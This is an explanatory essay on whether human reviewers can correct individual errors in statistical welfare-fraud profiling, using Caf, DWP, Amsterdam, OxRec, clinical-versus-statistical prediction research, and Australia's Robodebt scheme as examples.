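# Whether human review can change the outcome of a data-driven automated decision

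## How a score about a person becomes a decision, and where a human reviews it

Benefit agencies use statistics to choose whose claims to check, lenders to choose whom to refuse, employers to choose whom to interview, and border forces to choose whom to stop. This is called profiling, the automated processing of personal data to estimate something about a person, such as their risk of fraud, from traits they share with others. It produces a score, which is a number or category attached to that person. In many of these systems, a human is involved at some point between the score and its consequences, and agencies cite this when critics ask what happens if the score is wrong. Human review means that a person with the power to change the result examines the system's output, either before the decision or after a complaint.

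Profiling is used on people against whom there is no evidence. *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for testing profiling systems for discrimination, makes this part of its definition. An agency uses general criteria because it has no concrete information about an offence, and someone who fits the profile is no more a suspect than someone chosen at random.

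### From past cases to a sanction

Ruth is an invented claimant in an invented city. She works part-time, draws an in-work benefit and lives with her son, a 20-year-old student. Everything she has declared is correct. Most parts of the system that selects her come from a real one, which Caf, the French family-benefits agency, describes in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

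Building such a system starts with past cases in which someone has established the truth. Caf used 12,000 randomly selected files that its staff had checked, and it defined its target as an overpayment of at least €600 that ran for at least six months. Of those files, 18% met the definition. Because the files were drawn at random, 18% is a fair estimate of the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that meets the definition. Amsterdam took a different approach with Smart Check, which it piloted on welfare applications in 2023 and then shelved. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the city had trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, and the city admitted that the label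 was open to interpretation. A model trained on such labels partly predicts what earlier caseworkers found suspicious.

Next the builders look for traits that correlate with what they want to find. In Caf's sample, 32% of households with a child over 19 had a large and lasting overpayment, against 17% of the others. Caf's method, logistic regression, gives each trait a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum *x* into a score between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This means each trait multiplies the odds. Caf publishes the multipliers. In one version of the model, those for traits like Ruth's are 1.5 for a child over 19, 1.5 for a child who studies, 1.5 for benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month, and 1.9 for an in-work benefit of €150 to €250 a month. Multiplied together, these come to about 6.4. If a household with none of these traits has a 5% chance of an overpayment, or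 odds of 5 to 95, and nothing else about Ruth affects the result, her odds are about 32 to 95 and her score is 0.25.

A threshold turns the score into an action. Amsterdam set its threshold at 0.56. Rotterdam instead ranked recipients and, on average, investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Small details can decide the outcome for people near the threshold. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes an earlier French model with a threshold of roughly 0.6. A recipient with a score of 0.52 could cross it because three to four months had passed since her last email to the agency, and her score would fall again at five months.

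Ruth's city sets its threshold at 0.20, so the system flags her for a check. In Amsterdam, an investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the person to a meeting or visit the home. If the investigator finds an overpayment, Ruth has to repay it. She may also face a penalty if the investigator concludes that she hid something on purpose.

What people loosely call fraud systems can correctly flag an overpayment even when the claimant was not dishonest. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, splits the overpayments of 2025–26 into £6.8 billion of suspected fraud, £2.0 billion of honest mistakes by claimants and £1.1 billion of mistakes by officials. Nearly a third of the money therefore involved no suspicion of fraud. Caf says that it looks for errors, and only 7% of the checks that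 its previous model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

### True of the group, false of the member

Caf says the score takes older children into account because children over 19 more often have jobs and parents forget to report the pay. A child counts as a dependant only while earning less than 55% of the minimum wage. Ruth's son has no job. Her neighbour's son, who is the same age and on the same course, works evenings, and the neighbour has not reported it. Both files contain the same four traits, so they receive the same score.

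Both women belong to the group that the 32% describes. For the other 68% of households with a child over 19, the prediction would be false. The correlation is stronger for households that drew more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, but even there only 42% had a large and lasting overpayment. The formal argument about a reviewer with only the same data starts from the fact that nothing in the two files distinguishes Ruth from her neighbour.

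Suppose now that the city has 10,000 claimants, that 1,000 of them have received too much, and that the system flags 500.

| | Received too much | Received the right amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 8,650 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Ruth is one of the 350 false positives, people the system flags who did not receive too much. Her neighbour is one of the 150 people flagged correctly. The 850 claimants who received too much but were not flagged are false negatives. The base rate, the share of all claimants who received too much, is 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, is 150 in 500, or 30%. The system is therefore three times as precise as picking claimants at random, but it is still wrong about 70% of the people it flags.

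Real figures follow a similar pattern. Lighthouse Reports found that 35% of households flagged by the earlier French model had to repay something, whereas random checks in 2016 and 2017 had found a debt in about 15% of cases. The comparison is rough because the years differ. DWP has a model that screens requests for advances, the early payments that new Universal Credit claimants can ask for. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. But DWP counts a flag as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment. The model is therefore judged by the decisions of the reviewers who are meant to catch its errors, and a mistaken refusal counts as a success.

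### Three points of review

A reviewer may have to confirm a recommendation before it takes effect, as with Universal Credit advances. When the model rates a request as high risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. Staff declined about 2,300 flagged requests a year over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* states that the employee does not see the risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in control cases, so a referral alone is weak evidence that the model rated a request as high risk. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a different DWP system that also hides this information from caseworkers and sends them a random mix of high- and low-scoring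 cases. Foxglove, which had set out to sue, concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review.

Amsterdam took the opposite course. According to the municipality's register entry, Smart Check supports the caseworker, and the data that led to the label is visible. Hiding the score protects against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it, while showing the reasons helps the reviewer see where to look. A reviewer who could only raise Ruth's risk level would not help her at all. Under Risk Based Verification, a British method of sorting benefit applicants by how much proof to demand, staff could not downgrade the risk group that the algorithm had assigned, the campaign group medConfidential (2020) reported.

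Elsewhere the reviewer investigates people whom the system has already flagged. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, a register entry, describes a system that the city stopped using in 2022. Its score helped decide whom to invite to an interview. An income consultant then went over the recipient's situation with them and decided whether the benefit was lawful, following the same procedure however the recipient had been selected. Such a reviewer can see evidence that the system never had, such as bank statements, the household itself and the claimant's own account. How much the reviewer sees depends on the kind of check. Caf's model led to 166,000 checks in 2024, a third of them on site and the rest on paper.

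French controllers also help decide whom to investigate. Each month Caf scores every recipient, and controllers work from a list in descending order of risk. They may depart from that order because of other information or to plan their home visits efficiently. Choosing a name from the list and checking the person are separate acts, and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens wants agencies to be able to test each selection separately for discrimination. The distinction also matters legally. The ethics committee of Cnaf, the national fund above the local Caf offices, sees a real risk that a decision will count as automated despite human involvement if the score determines it.

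The last stage of human review is reconsideration after a complaint. DWP's staff make every decision on an advance, and a claimant can appeal through the ordinary process; there is no separate process for the model. The official who reconsiders usually has the decision, the recorded reasons and whatever the claimant sends in. These papers are unlikely to include the score, because the employee who refused the payment never saw it. Complaints also cover only a small share of the errors. If an investigator checks Ruth and finds nothing, she has no adverse decision to appeal against, and the claimants behind the 850 false negatives will not complain about errors in their favour.

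### What "changing the outcome" can mean

At any of these points one can ask whether the reviewer changes the outcome, and the question has three meanings.

Changing the outcome may mean reaching a different result, as when the system flags Ruth and the reviewer clears her. This is an override, a reviewer's departure from what the system recommended. Overrides are easy to count and easy to produce. If a reviewer clears 150 of the 500 flagged claimants at random, on average 105 of them will be false positives and 45 will have been flagged correctly. Of the 350 who remain flagged, 105 will be correct flags, so precision will still be 30%.

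A more accurate result also requires the reviewer to clear people like Ruth more often than people like her neighbour. Suppose the reviewer obtains the sons' wage records and uses them to clear 250 of the 350 false positives, but also wrongly clears 10 of the 150 people who were correctly flagged. Of the remaining 240 flags, 140 (58%) are correct. The wage records are additional information, meaning facts about the person that the system did not use and that help the reviewer tell whether its output is right.

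Human review may also leave the result the same but change the grounds for it. If the investigator finds wage slips for the neighbour's son, the neighbour has to repay, much as the score suggested, but the reason is now something about her own household. *Automating Suspicion* (Amnesty International, 2026) distinguishes a concrete observation about an individual, such as a mismatch between what an employer reports and what a claimant declares, from a score, which is a likelihood calculated from how similar people have behaved. The neighbour can dispute a wage slip much more easily than the claim that households like hers often receive too much. If an agency publishes only its override rate, the public can't tell whether its decisions were accurate or what grounds they rested on.

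### The two questions

Ruth's case raises the questions of whether a human reviewer can make a statistical decision more accurate about the person in front of them, and what the reviewer would need in order to do so.

Even if human review cleared every false positive before any sanction, it might not reduce discrimination or the other harm that comes with being selected. DWP found that in 2024–25 its model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. The flags were correct about equally often for both groups, so non-UK nationals also received more than twice as many wrong flags relative to their numbers. DWP sees minimal concern because a human decides every case and the median delay for flagged requests that staff then approve is one day. It has nevertheless committed to retraining the model. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens counts selection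 on grounds such as ethnicity as a disadvantage, even when the check goes unnoticed and no sanction follows. Amnesty International, which wants risk profiling banned in welfare, policing and migration, argues that a human who steps in before the final decision comes too late because the unequal treatment has already happened.

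## Why a reviewer with only the same data cannot correct individual errors

Nothing in their files distinguishes Ruth from her neighbour. Both women score 0.25, but only the neighbour has received too much. An official who has only these files would need luck to clear Ruth but not her neighbour.

### The argument

Let X be the data that the system uses about a person, and let Y be 1 if the thing looked for is true of that person and 0 if it is not. The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the share of people with exactly the data x for whom Y = 1. Assume that the system is as good as its data allow, so that its score s(x) equals this probability.

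A reviewer who knows only X now decides whom to clear. Two people with the same X may still get different decisions, because the reviewer was tired when the second file came up, or tossed a coin. But among people whose X is the same, none of that has any connection with Y. Within that group, being cleared and having broken the rule are independent of each other, so the probability of both is the product of the two:

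P(Y = 1 and cleared | X = x) = s(x) × P(cleared | X = x)

Dividing both sides by P(cleared | X = x) gives:

P(Y = 1 | cleared, X = x) = s(x)

The people the reviewer clears are therefore just as likely to have broken the rule as those who stay flagged, regardless of the reviewer's skill or effort.

A reviewer might instead use X to favour some profiles over others, such as by clearing every parent of a student. If the scores are right, that makes the selection worse. Suppose an agency can check 1,000 people and has 1,000 claimants who score 0.20 and 1,000 who score 0.10. Checking everyone who scores 0.20 finds 200 rule-breakers on average. Each time the reviewer replaces 100 of those claimants with 100 who score 0.10, the agency finds 10 fewer rule-breakers on average.

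### A thousand people with one profile

The 1,000 people who score 0.20 all have the same data, but 200 of them have broken the rule and 800 have not. The table compares two ways of reviewing them. One review clears 500 people without any new facts, and the other checks a document for each person. The document seems to confirm the suspicion for 90% of the rule-breakers and, wrongly, for 5% of the innocent.

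| | Rule-breakers | Innocent people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Still flagged after 500 clearances without new facts | about 100 | about 400 | 20% |
| Still flagged after the document check | 180 | 40 | 82% |

On average, the review without new facts spares 400 innocent people a check but also lets 100 rule-breakers go. If the reviewer chooses at random, the number of rule-breakers among the 500 people who stay flagged will fall between about 88 and 112 in 95% of reviews. Precision after the review can therefore reach 22% by chance, and an agency that looked at a single batch might credit its staff with the improvement.

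The document check works because its result depends on Y. A rule-breaker is 18 times as likely as an innocent person to get a confirming result (90% against 5%), so a confirming result multiplies the odds of rule-breaking by 18. The odds rise from 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, before the check to 18 to 4, or a probability of 82%, after a confirming result. If the document confirmed the suspicion for 30% of rule-breakers and 30% of innocent people, the ratio would be 1 and precision would stay at 20%.

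Even a good check makes errors. This one clears 20 rule-breakers and leaves 40 innocent people flagged. How much it achieves also depends on how many people in the group broke the rule. If only 20 of the 1,000 had, the same check would confirm 18 of them along with 49 innocent people, for a precision of 27%.

### Profiles that are not true of every member

Hildebrandt, in *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a survey for the European research network FIDIS, separates distributive from non-distributive group profiles. In a distributive profile, every member of the group has every attribute in the profile. Most profiles are non-distributive, and Hildebrandt warns of problems when someone applies such a profile to a member without taking this into account. The profile Ruth fits is non-distributive, because only some of the households in her group have an overpayment.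 On this account, data mining could be said to describe an abstract person who need not match anyone in particular. Some years earlier, Vedder (1999), in *KDD* (knowledge discovery in databases), had used "deindividualization" to mean judging people by the characteristics of a group instead of their own.

This differs from the complaint that the generalisation is wrong. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), an essay in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, considers four things people might mean when they object to not being treated as individuals. The first is that they were judged on a false or inaccurate generalisation about a group. Ruth cannot make that complaint. The French figures behind her city's model may be perfectly accurate for the group and still mislead about her.

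Amnesty International comes closer to her situation when it argues that a profile with some predictive power for a group will still be largely incorrect for individuals, and will deny them the chance to defy the trend. However, how often a profile is wrong about individuals depends on the group. If 900 of 1,000 people with the same data had broken the rule, the profile would be right about most of them, but a reviewer with only those data could not identify the other 100. Amnesty argues against relying on human review for other reasons, including automation bias and a lack of time.

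The philosopher Hinsch comes closest to the argument above in *Differences That Make a Difference*, although he writes about anyone who acts on a profile and does not discuss an official reviewing a score. Hinsch defines a profile as a conditional probability. He adds a rule from the philosophy of science that an estimate about an individual should use all the relevant evidence available, and should therefore rest on the most specific group for which that evidence makes a difference. In his example, many people in a neighbourhood default on loans, but self-employed women who live there may default much less often. A bank that knows this should not judge such a woman by the neighbourhood's overall default rate.

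Hinsch concludes from this that it can be fair to treat someone adversely on the basis of a statistically sound profile as long as nobody has fuller information. It becomes unfair once the agency knows, or could easily find out, that the profile gives the wrong result for that person. He compares this to Aristotle's idea of equity, the virtue of making exceptions where a generally good rule goes wrong. Hinsch admits that there is no clear line between what is easy to find out and what is not, and that there are limits to the personal information an agency may collect. The agency might find the wage record of Ruth's son with one query to a government database, but proof that an informal cleaning job never existed could be impossible to obtain.

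The argument about the reviewer requires only that a new fact distinguish between people who looked the same in the old data, as the sons' wage records do for Ruth and her neighbour. It therefore holds even though, as Hinsch correctly argues, statistics and individual facts are not different kinds of knowledge. Whatever we believe about a person draws on experience of similar people and situations. Even a wage slip counts as evidence only because wage slips are usually right.

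Whether information is additional therefore depends on what the model already uses. If the city feeds wage records into its model, they become part of X, and the two women receive different scores. A reviewer who sees the same wage records and nothing more then has no information beyond the model's, just like the official at the start.

### Ways out

The argument depends on the reviewer knowing only X and on the score being the right probability for people with those data. Both conditions can fail in practice. A probability alone also does not determine what an agency should do.

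A reviewer can learn something new from the case file, because "the same data" means only the data that the system used, which may be much less than the file contains. For example, a claimant's file might hold a letter explaining that her son has left his job. If the model uses only coded fields, the letter is additional information, even though the agency had it all along. An official who looks only at the fields behind the score gains nothing from the letter.

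Sometimes the decisive fact does not exist yet. Records can show whether Ruth received too much last year, but they can't show whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention the old friends whom a parolee happens to meet in the first days out of jail. No reviewer can examine that meeting before deciding on parole. New facts can still help with the prediction by placing the prisoner in a more specific group, but they can't show which members of the group will reoffend.

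**The data about the person are wrong.** Suppose a clerk mistyped the amount of Ruth's in-work benefit, and the true amount carries no extra weight in the model. Without the multiplier of 1.9, her odds fall to about 17 to 95 and her score to 0.15, below the city's threshold of 0.20. Correcting the entry clears Ruth but leaves her neighbour flagged. To find the mistake, the reviewer normally needs information from outside X, such as a payment record. Occasionally an error is visible in X itself, as when a mother's date of birth is later than her son's.

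A correct entry puts Ruth in the right group, but it does not show whether she is one of the minority in that group who received too much. If the clerk had made the opposite mistake and entered an amount too low to count, the correction would have raised her score and flagged her, although she owes nothing.

When the model is wrong, a reviewer can do better with the same data, because the score is not the probability that those data support. The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, has used an algorithm called OxRec to estimate the risk of reoffending since 2018, according to the state secretary's answers to parliament in van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate, found swapped formulas in the algorithm and calculated that about a quarter of the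 recommendations misjudged the risk as a result. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, in *Principes voor profilering* (2026), reports that OxRec is used about 44,000 times a year, so a quarter would mean some 11,000 wrong assessments annually. The state committee also relays the inspectorate's findings that OxRec relied on badly outdated data and had been developed for a different population.

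A probation officer with the correct formula could have recalculated each score from the data already on file. But doing this case by case would make little sense, since fixing the swapped formulas once corrects every later score. The corrected score is still only a probability, and it is the same for everyone with the same data.

A model can also go out of date without containing any mistake. Suppose employers in Ruth's city start sending wage data straight to the benefit agency, so that parents no longer have to report what their children earn. The share of households with her profile that are overpaid falls from 25% to 5%, but the old model still gives them all a score of 0.25. An official who knows about the reform can see that the scores are too high. With the new figure, the city would clear every household with this profile and be wrong about one in 20. That would be a large improvement,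 and it would not require anyone to learn anything about Ruth.

**The agency weighs the errors differently.** The choice of threshold depends on how bad the agency considers each kind of error. Let *w* be the harm of checking an innocent person and *m* the harm of missing an overpayment. For a person with probability *p* of having been overpaid, a check causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*w*, and leaving the person alone causes an average harm of *pm*. The check is worthwhile when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*, or when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *m*). The city's threshold of 0.20 is therefore right if missing an overpayment is four times as bad as checking an innocent person. A city that considered the two errors equally bad would set its threshold at 0.50.

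Hinsch builds a similar choice into a proposed fairness index for profiles. The index is the share of true cases that a profile finds, multiplied by a weight, minus the share of innocent people it flags. In Ruth's city those shares are 15% and about 4%. Hinsch holds that the weight must vary with the burdens and benefits of each procedure. If the burden is a serious punishment, it may be better to let some guilty people go than to punish innocent ones. If the purpose is to protect children from abuse, it may be better to protect some who do not need it than to miss those who do. No choice of weight helps to tell Ruth from her neighbour, because both score 0.25 and any threshold treats them alike.

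A reviewer may have a reason to be lenient with Ruth, for example that she is seriously ill and a home visit would distress her. That may be a good reason to leave her alone. It helps the reviewer judge how much a mistaken check would harm her, but not whether she has received too much.

| What happens | Ruth | Her neighbour | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer obtains both sons' wage records | Cleared | Still flagged | The individual cases |
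| A reviewer corrects a mistyped amount in Ruth's file | Cleared | Still flagged | One case |
| The city updates the model, and the profile's score falls to 0.05 | Cleared | Cleared | The rule for everyone with the profile |
| The city raises the threshold to 0.30 | Cleared | Cleared | The rule for everyone |

An official who applies a new model or a higher threshold to a single complainant creates a different problem by treating people with the same data unequally. If Ruth and her neighbour both score 0.25 and only Ruth complains, the official may decide that 0.25 is too low to justify a check and clear her. The result happens to be right, but the reason applies equally to the neighbour and everyone else who scores 0.25, so the city should either extend it to all of them or not use it for Ruth.

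### Meehl's broken leg and the evidence on human judgement

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people see patterns in a file that no formula captures. They compare clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula weighs it. The debate took shape with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 comparisons, and the human judges did not clearly beat the formula in any of them.

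Meehl nevertheless allowed an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula may predict very reliably whether a man will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula has no weight for them, yet a broken leg is easy to confirm and obviously affects the prediction. In the terms used above, it is additional information with a very high ratio. The fact that Ruth's son has no job plays a similar role in her case, because the suspicion rested on the possibility that he was earning.

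Dawes and colleagues report that in studies where the judge and the formula had identical data, the formula was uniformly superior. This goes further than the probability argument, which implies only that the reviewer cannot do better than a correct score. People tend to do worse because they weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. Researchers have split such judgements into a random part, a part that a weighted sum of the data can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Only the part that a weighted sum could reproduce was related to actual outcomes. This answers the experienced official fairly directly, at least for the kinds of judgement the researchers studied.

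Having more information did not reliably make the human judges more accurate. In Pennsylvania, interviewers met prisoners who were up for parole, had access to their records, and rated their prospects. Within a year the parole board counted about a quarter of the released prisoners as failures. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula based on three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which is also modest.

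The largest count from this period is Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They collected 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and company bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the human judges were clearly more accurate in 8. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. The judges' training and experience made little or no difference.

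In most of the 136 studies, the human judges had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did. A 1943 comparison of predictions of students' grades is typical. The formula used an aptitude score and the school record, while the counsellors also had personality inventories, further test scores and an interview with each student. The counsellors did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men. A reviewer therefore needs additional information to improve on a correct score, but having it is far from sufficient. Much of what people learn in an interview has little to do with the outcome, and they may give it too much weight.

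Grove and Meehl found no common feature in the 8 studies in which human judges did better, and attributed these results to a combination of chance and the judges' extra information. Dawes and colleagues describe two medical exceptions in which such information seems to have mattered. In one, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patient and taken a history, as well as reading the test results, made better predictions than the APACHE-II scoring system. The doctor's advantage may well have been real, but a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than such judgement did. Managers also had inside information in a 1990 business study, which recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight.

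Letting people adjust a formula's answer did not help in the few settings tested by 1993. In one experiment, researchers asked participants which of two baseball players had won an award and told them that picking the player from the higher-placed team was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew little about baseball averaged below 70%, and those who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

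These results may not fully apply to a benefit office. The judges were mostly estimating something they could not look up, such as a future crime or a patient's survival, whereas an investigator with a wage slip is establishing whether something happened. Grove and Meehl also left out comparisons in which the human judges could decline to predict in difficult cases while the formula had to predict in all of them. This was a fair way to compare two methods of prediction, but the 136 studies therefore did not test a reviewer who follows the score by default and departs from it only when they find the equivalent of a broken leg.

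## What a reviewer has to examine to go beyond the correlation

To clear Ruth and leave her neighbour flagged, a reviewer needs a fact that differs between the two women and bears on whether each received too much. The simplest place to look is the data behind the score. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came out only because one person looked into the result.

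*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a distinction that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw between appeal and recourse. An appeal corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data, while recourse assumes the decision was right and lists changes that would produce a different one, without correcting the data. Ruth's list would include her son giving up his course. That would lower her score from 0.25 to 0.18 and the city would leave her alone, although her benefit was correct all along.

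Ruth can also tell the reviewer that her son has no job. Her word alone is weak evidence, because her neighbour might say the same, but it gives the reviewer a reason to look for a wage record.

The causes behind a score are harder to use. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts defaults accurately. A single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare gets the same poor rating as an applicant who has faced no such disadvantage. They argue that treating the two alike is unjust, and that people who rely on such scores should suspend belief and gather more information. But they accept that the mother may be a high credit risk, and knowing why does not lower that risk. The cause may be a good reason to offer her different terms, but it makes the prediction more accurate only if it shows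 that the old pattern no longer applies to her, for instance because her child starts school next month.

Sometimes the facts are clear but the rule does not fit them. Suppose Ruth's son was injured in a former job and the employer paid his compensation through the payroll. The wage record is correct, but whoever wrote the rule about children's earnings had wages in mind, not compensation for an injury. More documents will not settle whether the payment should count, so the reviewer has to consider what the rule is for. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms? (2026)* suggests that we may want a human decision-maker to follow a rule in most cases but override it when the data contain errors or unusual facts make the rule unreliable.

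### Past facts and predictions

How much a review can achieve depends on whether the decision is about something that has already happened. A reviewer can use information from an employer, a bank or the agency's own records to check whether Ruth's son had a job in March and whether she reported his pay, but cannot yet check whether Ruth would repay a loan.

In a made-up example, a payroll search finds nothing for 95% of the households like Ruth's that received the right amount, and for 2% of those that received too much. If it finds nothing for Ruth, the probability that she was overpaid falls from 25% to 0.7%. Now suppose a reviewer learns that a prisoner with a 25% chance of reoffending has a job waiting for him. Even if that halves the odds, his risk is still 14%. The reviewer has a better estimate but still cannot tell whether he will reoffend.

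Mistakes about the past are also easier to prove than mistakes in a forecast. If the city wrongly decides that Ruth owes money, she can produce the wage record. A prisoner who stays in jail because of a forecast can't show that he would have kept out of trouble, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even if the prisoner goes free and commits no crime, that doesn't show 14% was the wrong figure.

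*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) connects this with criminal law's treatment of people as agents who form intentions, act on them and have an open future. In one of its examples, 99% of the audience at a concert has not bought a ticket, and someone who did buy one is prosecuted because, statistically, they probably didn't. Paying has made no difference to how the state treats them, and people have little incentive to obey the law if they will be punished for what others do. The concertgoer can at least produce the ticket, but someone contesting a prediction has no equivalent evidence to show.

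Many decisions combine past facts with forecasts. A lender can verify an applicant's income and existing debts, and a reviewer can correct errors in them, but the forecast based on them can't be verified in the same way. Some past facts are also hard to verify. Records can show how much a claimant was overpaid, but whether she hid income on purpose depends on what she knew at the time, so a penalty for dishonesty needs evidence beyond what proves the debt.

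### Robodebt

Australia once checked people's actual earnings but largely stopped doing so. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefit agency Centrelink, claimed back supposed overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains the overview of its findings. Robodebt applied a fixed calculation to annual income data rather than scoring people by risk, but it had the same problem Ruth faces, because people with identical data could have very different debts, or none.

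Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer reported for a period, often the whole financial year. DHS compared this total with what the person had declared and asked them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period. The system recorded an overpayment wherever the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit.

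Mia and Jack are invented claimants who each receive a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. They can earn another A$300 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above that. Mia is a student who claims from July to December without working, then takes a job at A$1,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Jack claims all year and doesn't declare six fortnights of work that paid A$1,300 each. Each employer reports one total for the financial year, which begins in July in Australia.

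| | Mia | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights on benefit | 13 | 26 |
| Earnings for the year | A$13,000 | A$7,800 |
| Average per fortnight | A$500 | A$300 |
| Overpayment according to the average | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Overpayment according to actual earnings | A$0 | A$3,000 |

A reviewer who looked at their payslips would clear Mia and catch Jack. Mia's situation is common because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. Carney (2018) compares income averaging to inferring Australia's droughts and floods from its average yearly rainfall.

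For years, DHS had matched its records against the tax office's and used discrepancies to decide whom to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer looked through the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if not, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. If DHS raised a debt, it did so only after these checks.

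Robodebt was designed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The employer's total became enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and DHS could add a 10% penalty automatically. Some recipients had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Others, like Mia, confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's main online phase.

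By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaged income, though Services Australia, the successor to DHS, says that the agency calculated "some debts" this way.

When people didn't reply, the system treated the debt as confirmed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and many of the letters concerned benefits that had ended years before. Deanna Amato, a local government worker, never saw the eight letters that Centrelink sent to her old address. Centrelink raised a debt of A$2,754 and took her tax refund. After she went to court, it used its existing powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019), and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

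Putting an official back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 DHS also ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases, but when nobody responded, they still relied on the employer's total to raise a debt. They had no more information about fortnightly earnings than the automated system did. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the online system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The missing information mattered because, as the commission found, averaging could not establish a debt without other evidence.

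In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged data could not prove Amato's debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Some recipients had been overpaid, and irregular work makes it hard to declare earnings correctly. But nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would have been worth collecting if the government had recalculated them from payslips.

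Even payslips do not help if the official applies the wrong rule to them. Until 2020 the department also used income apportionment, which spread the pay on individual payslips over days and fortnights in which the person had not worked. The Ombudsman found in 2023 that this was unlawful too, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025).

### Does individual justice need a human?

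*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines individual justice as the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. A scoring model only generalises from earlier cases, so even a very accurate one does not provide individual justice in this sense.

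Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination. Ruth's city is consistent when it gives her and her neighbour the same score. In machine learning, "individual fairness" usually means something close to consistency, namely that similar people should get similar results. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual justice contradicts this idea, though the two sound similar. Non-discrimination concerns questions such as whether the city flags too many foreign nationals, and the answer does not depend on what Ruth's son earned.

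These aims can conflict. If a reviewer checks the wage record only for Ruth, her case is decided correctly, but another claimant with the same data and an equally innocent explanation stays flagged. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can itself create inequities. In Robodebt, for example, Amato had lawyers and a court case, while some others paid money they did not owe because they could not prove they didn't owe it. Amato told Victoria Legal Aid (2019), "I'm stunned that it was recalculated so easily after I took legal action."

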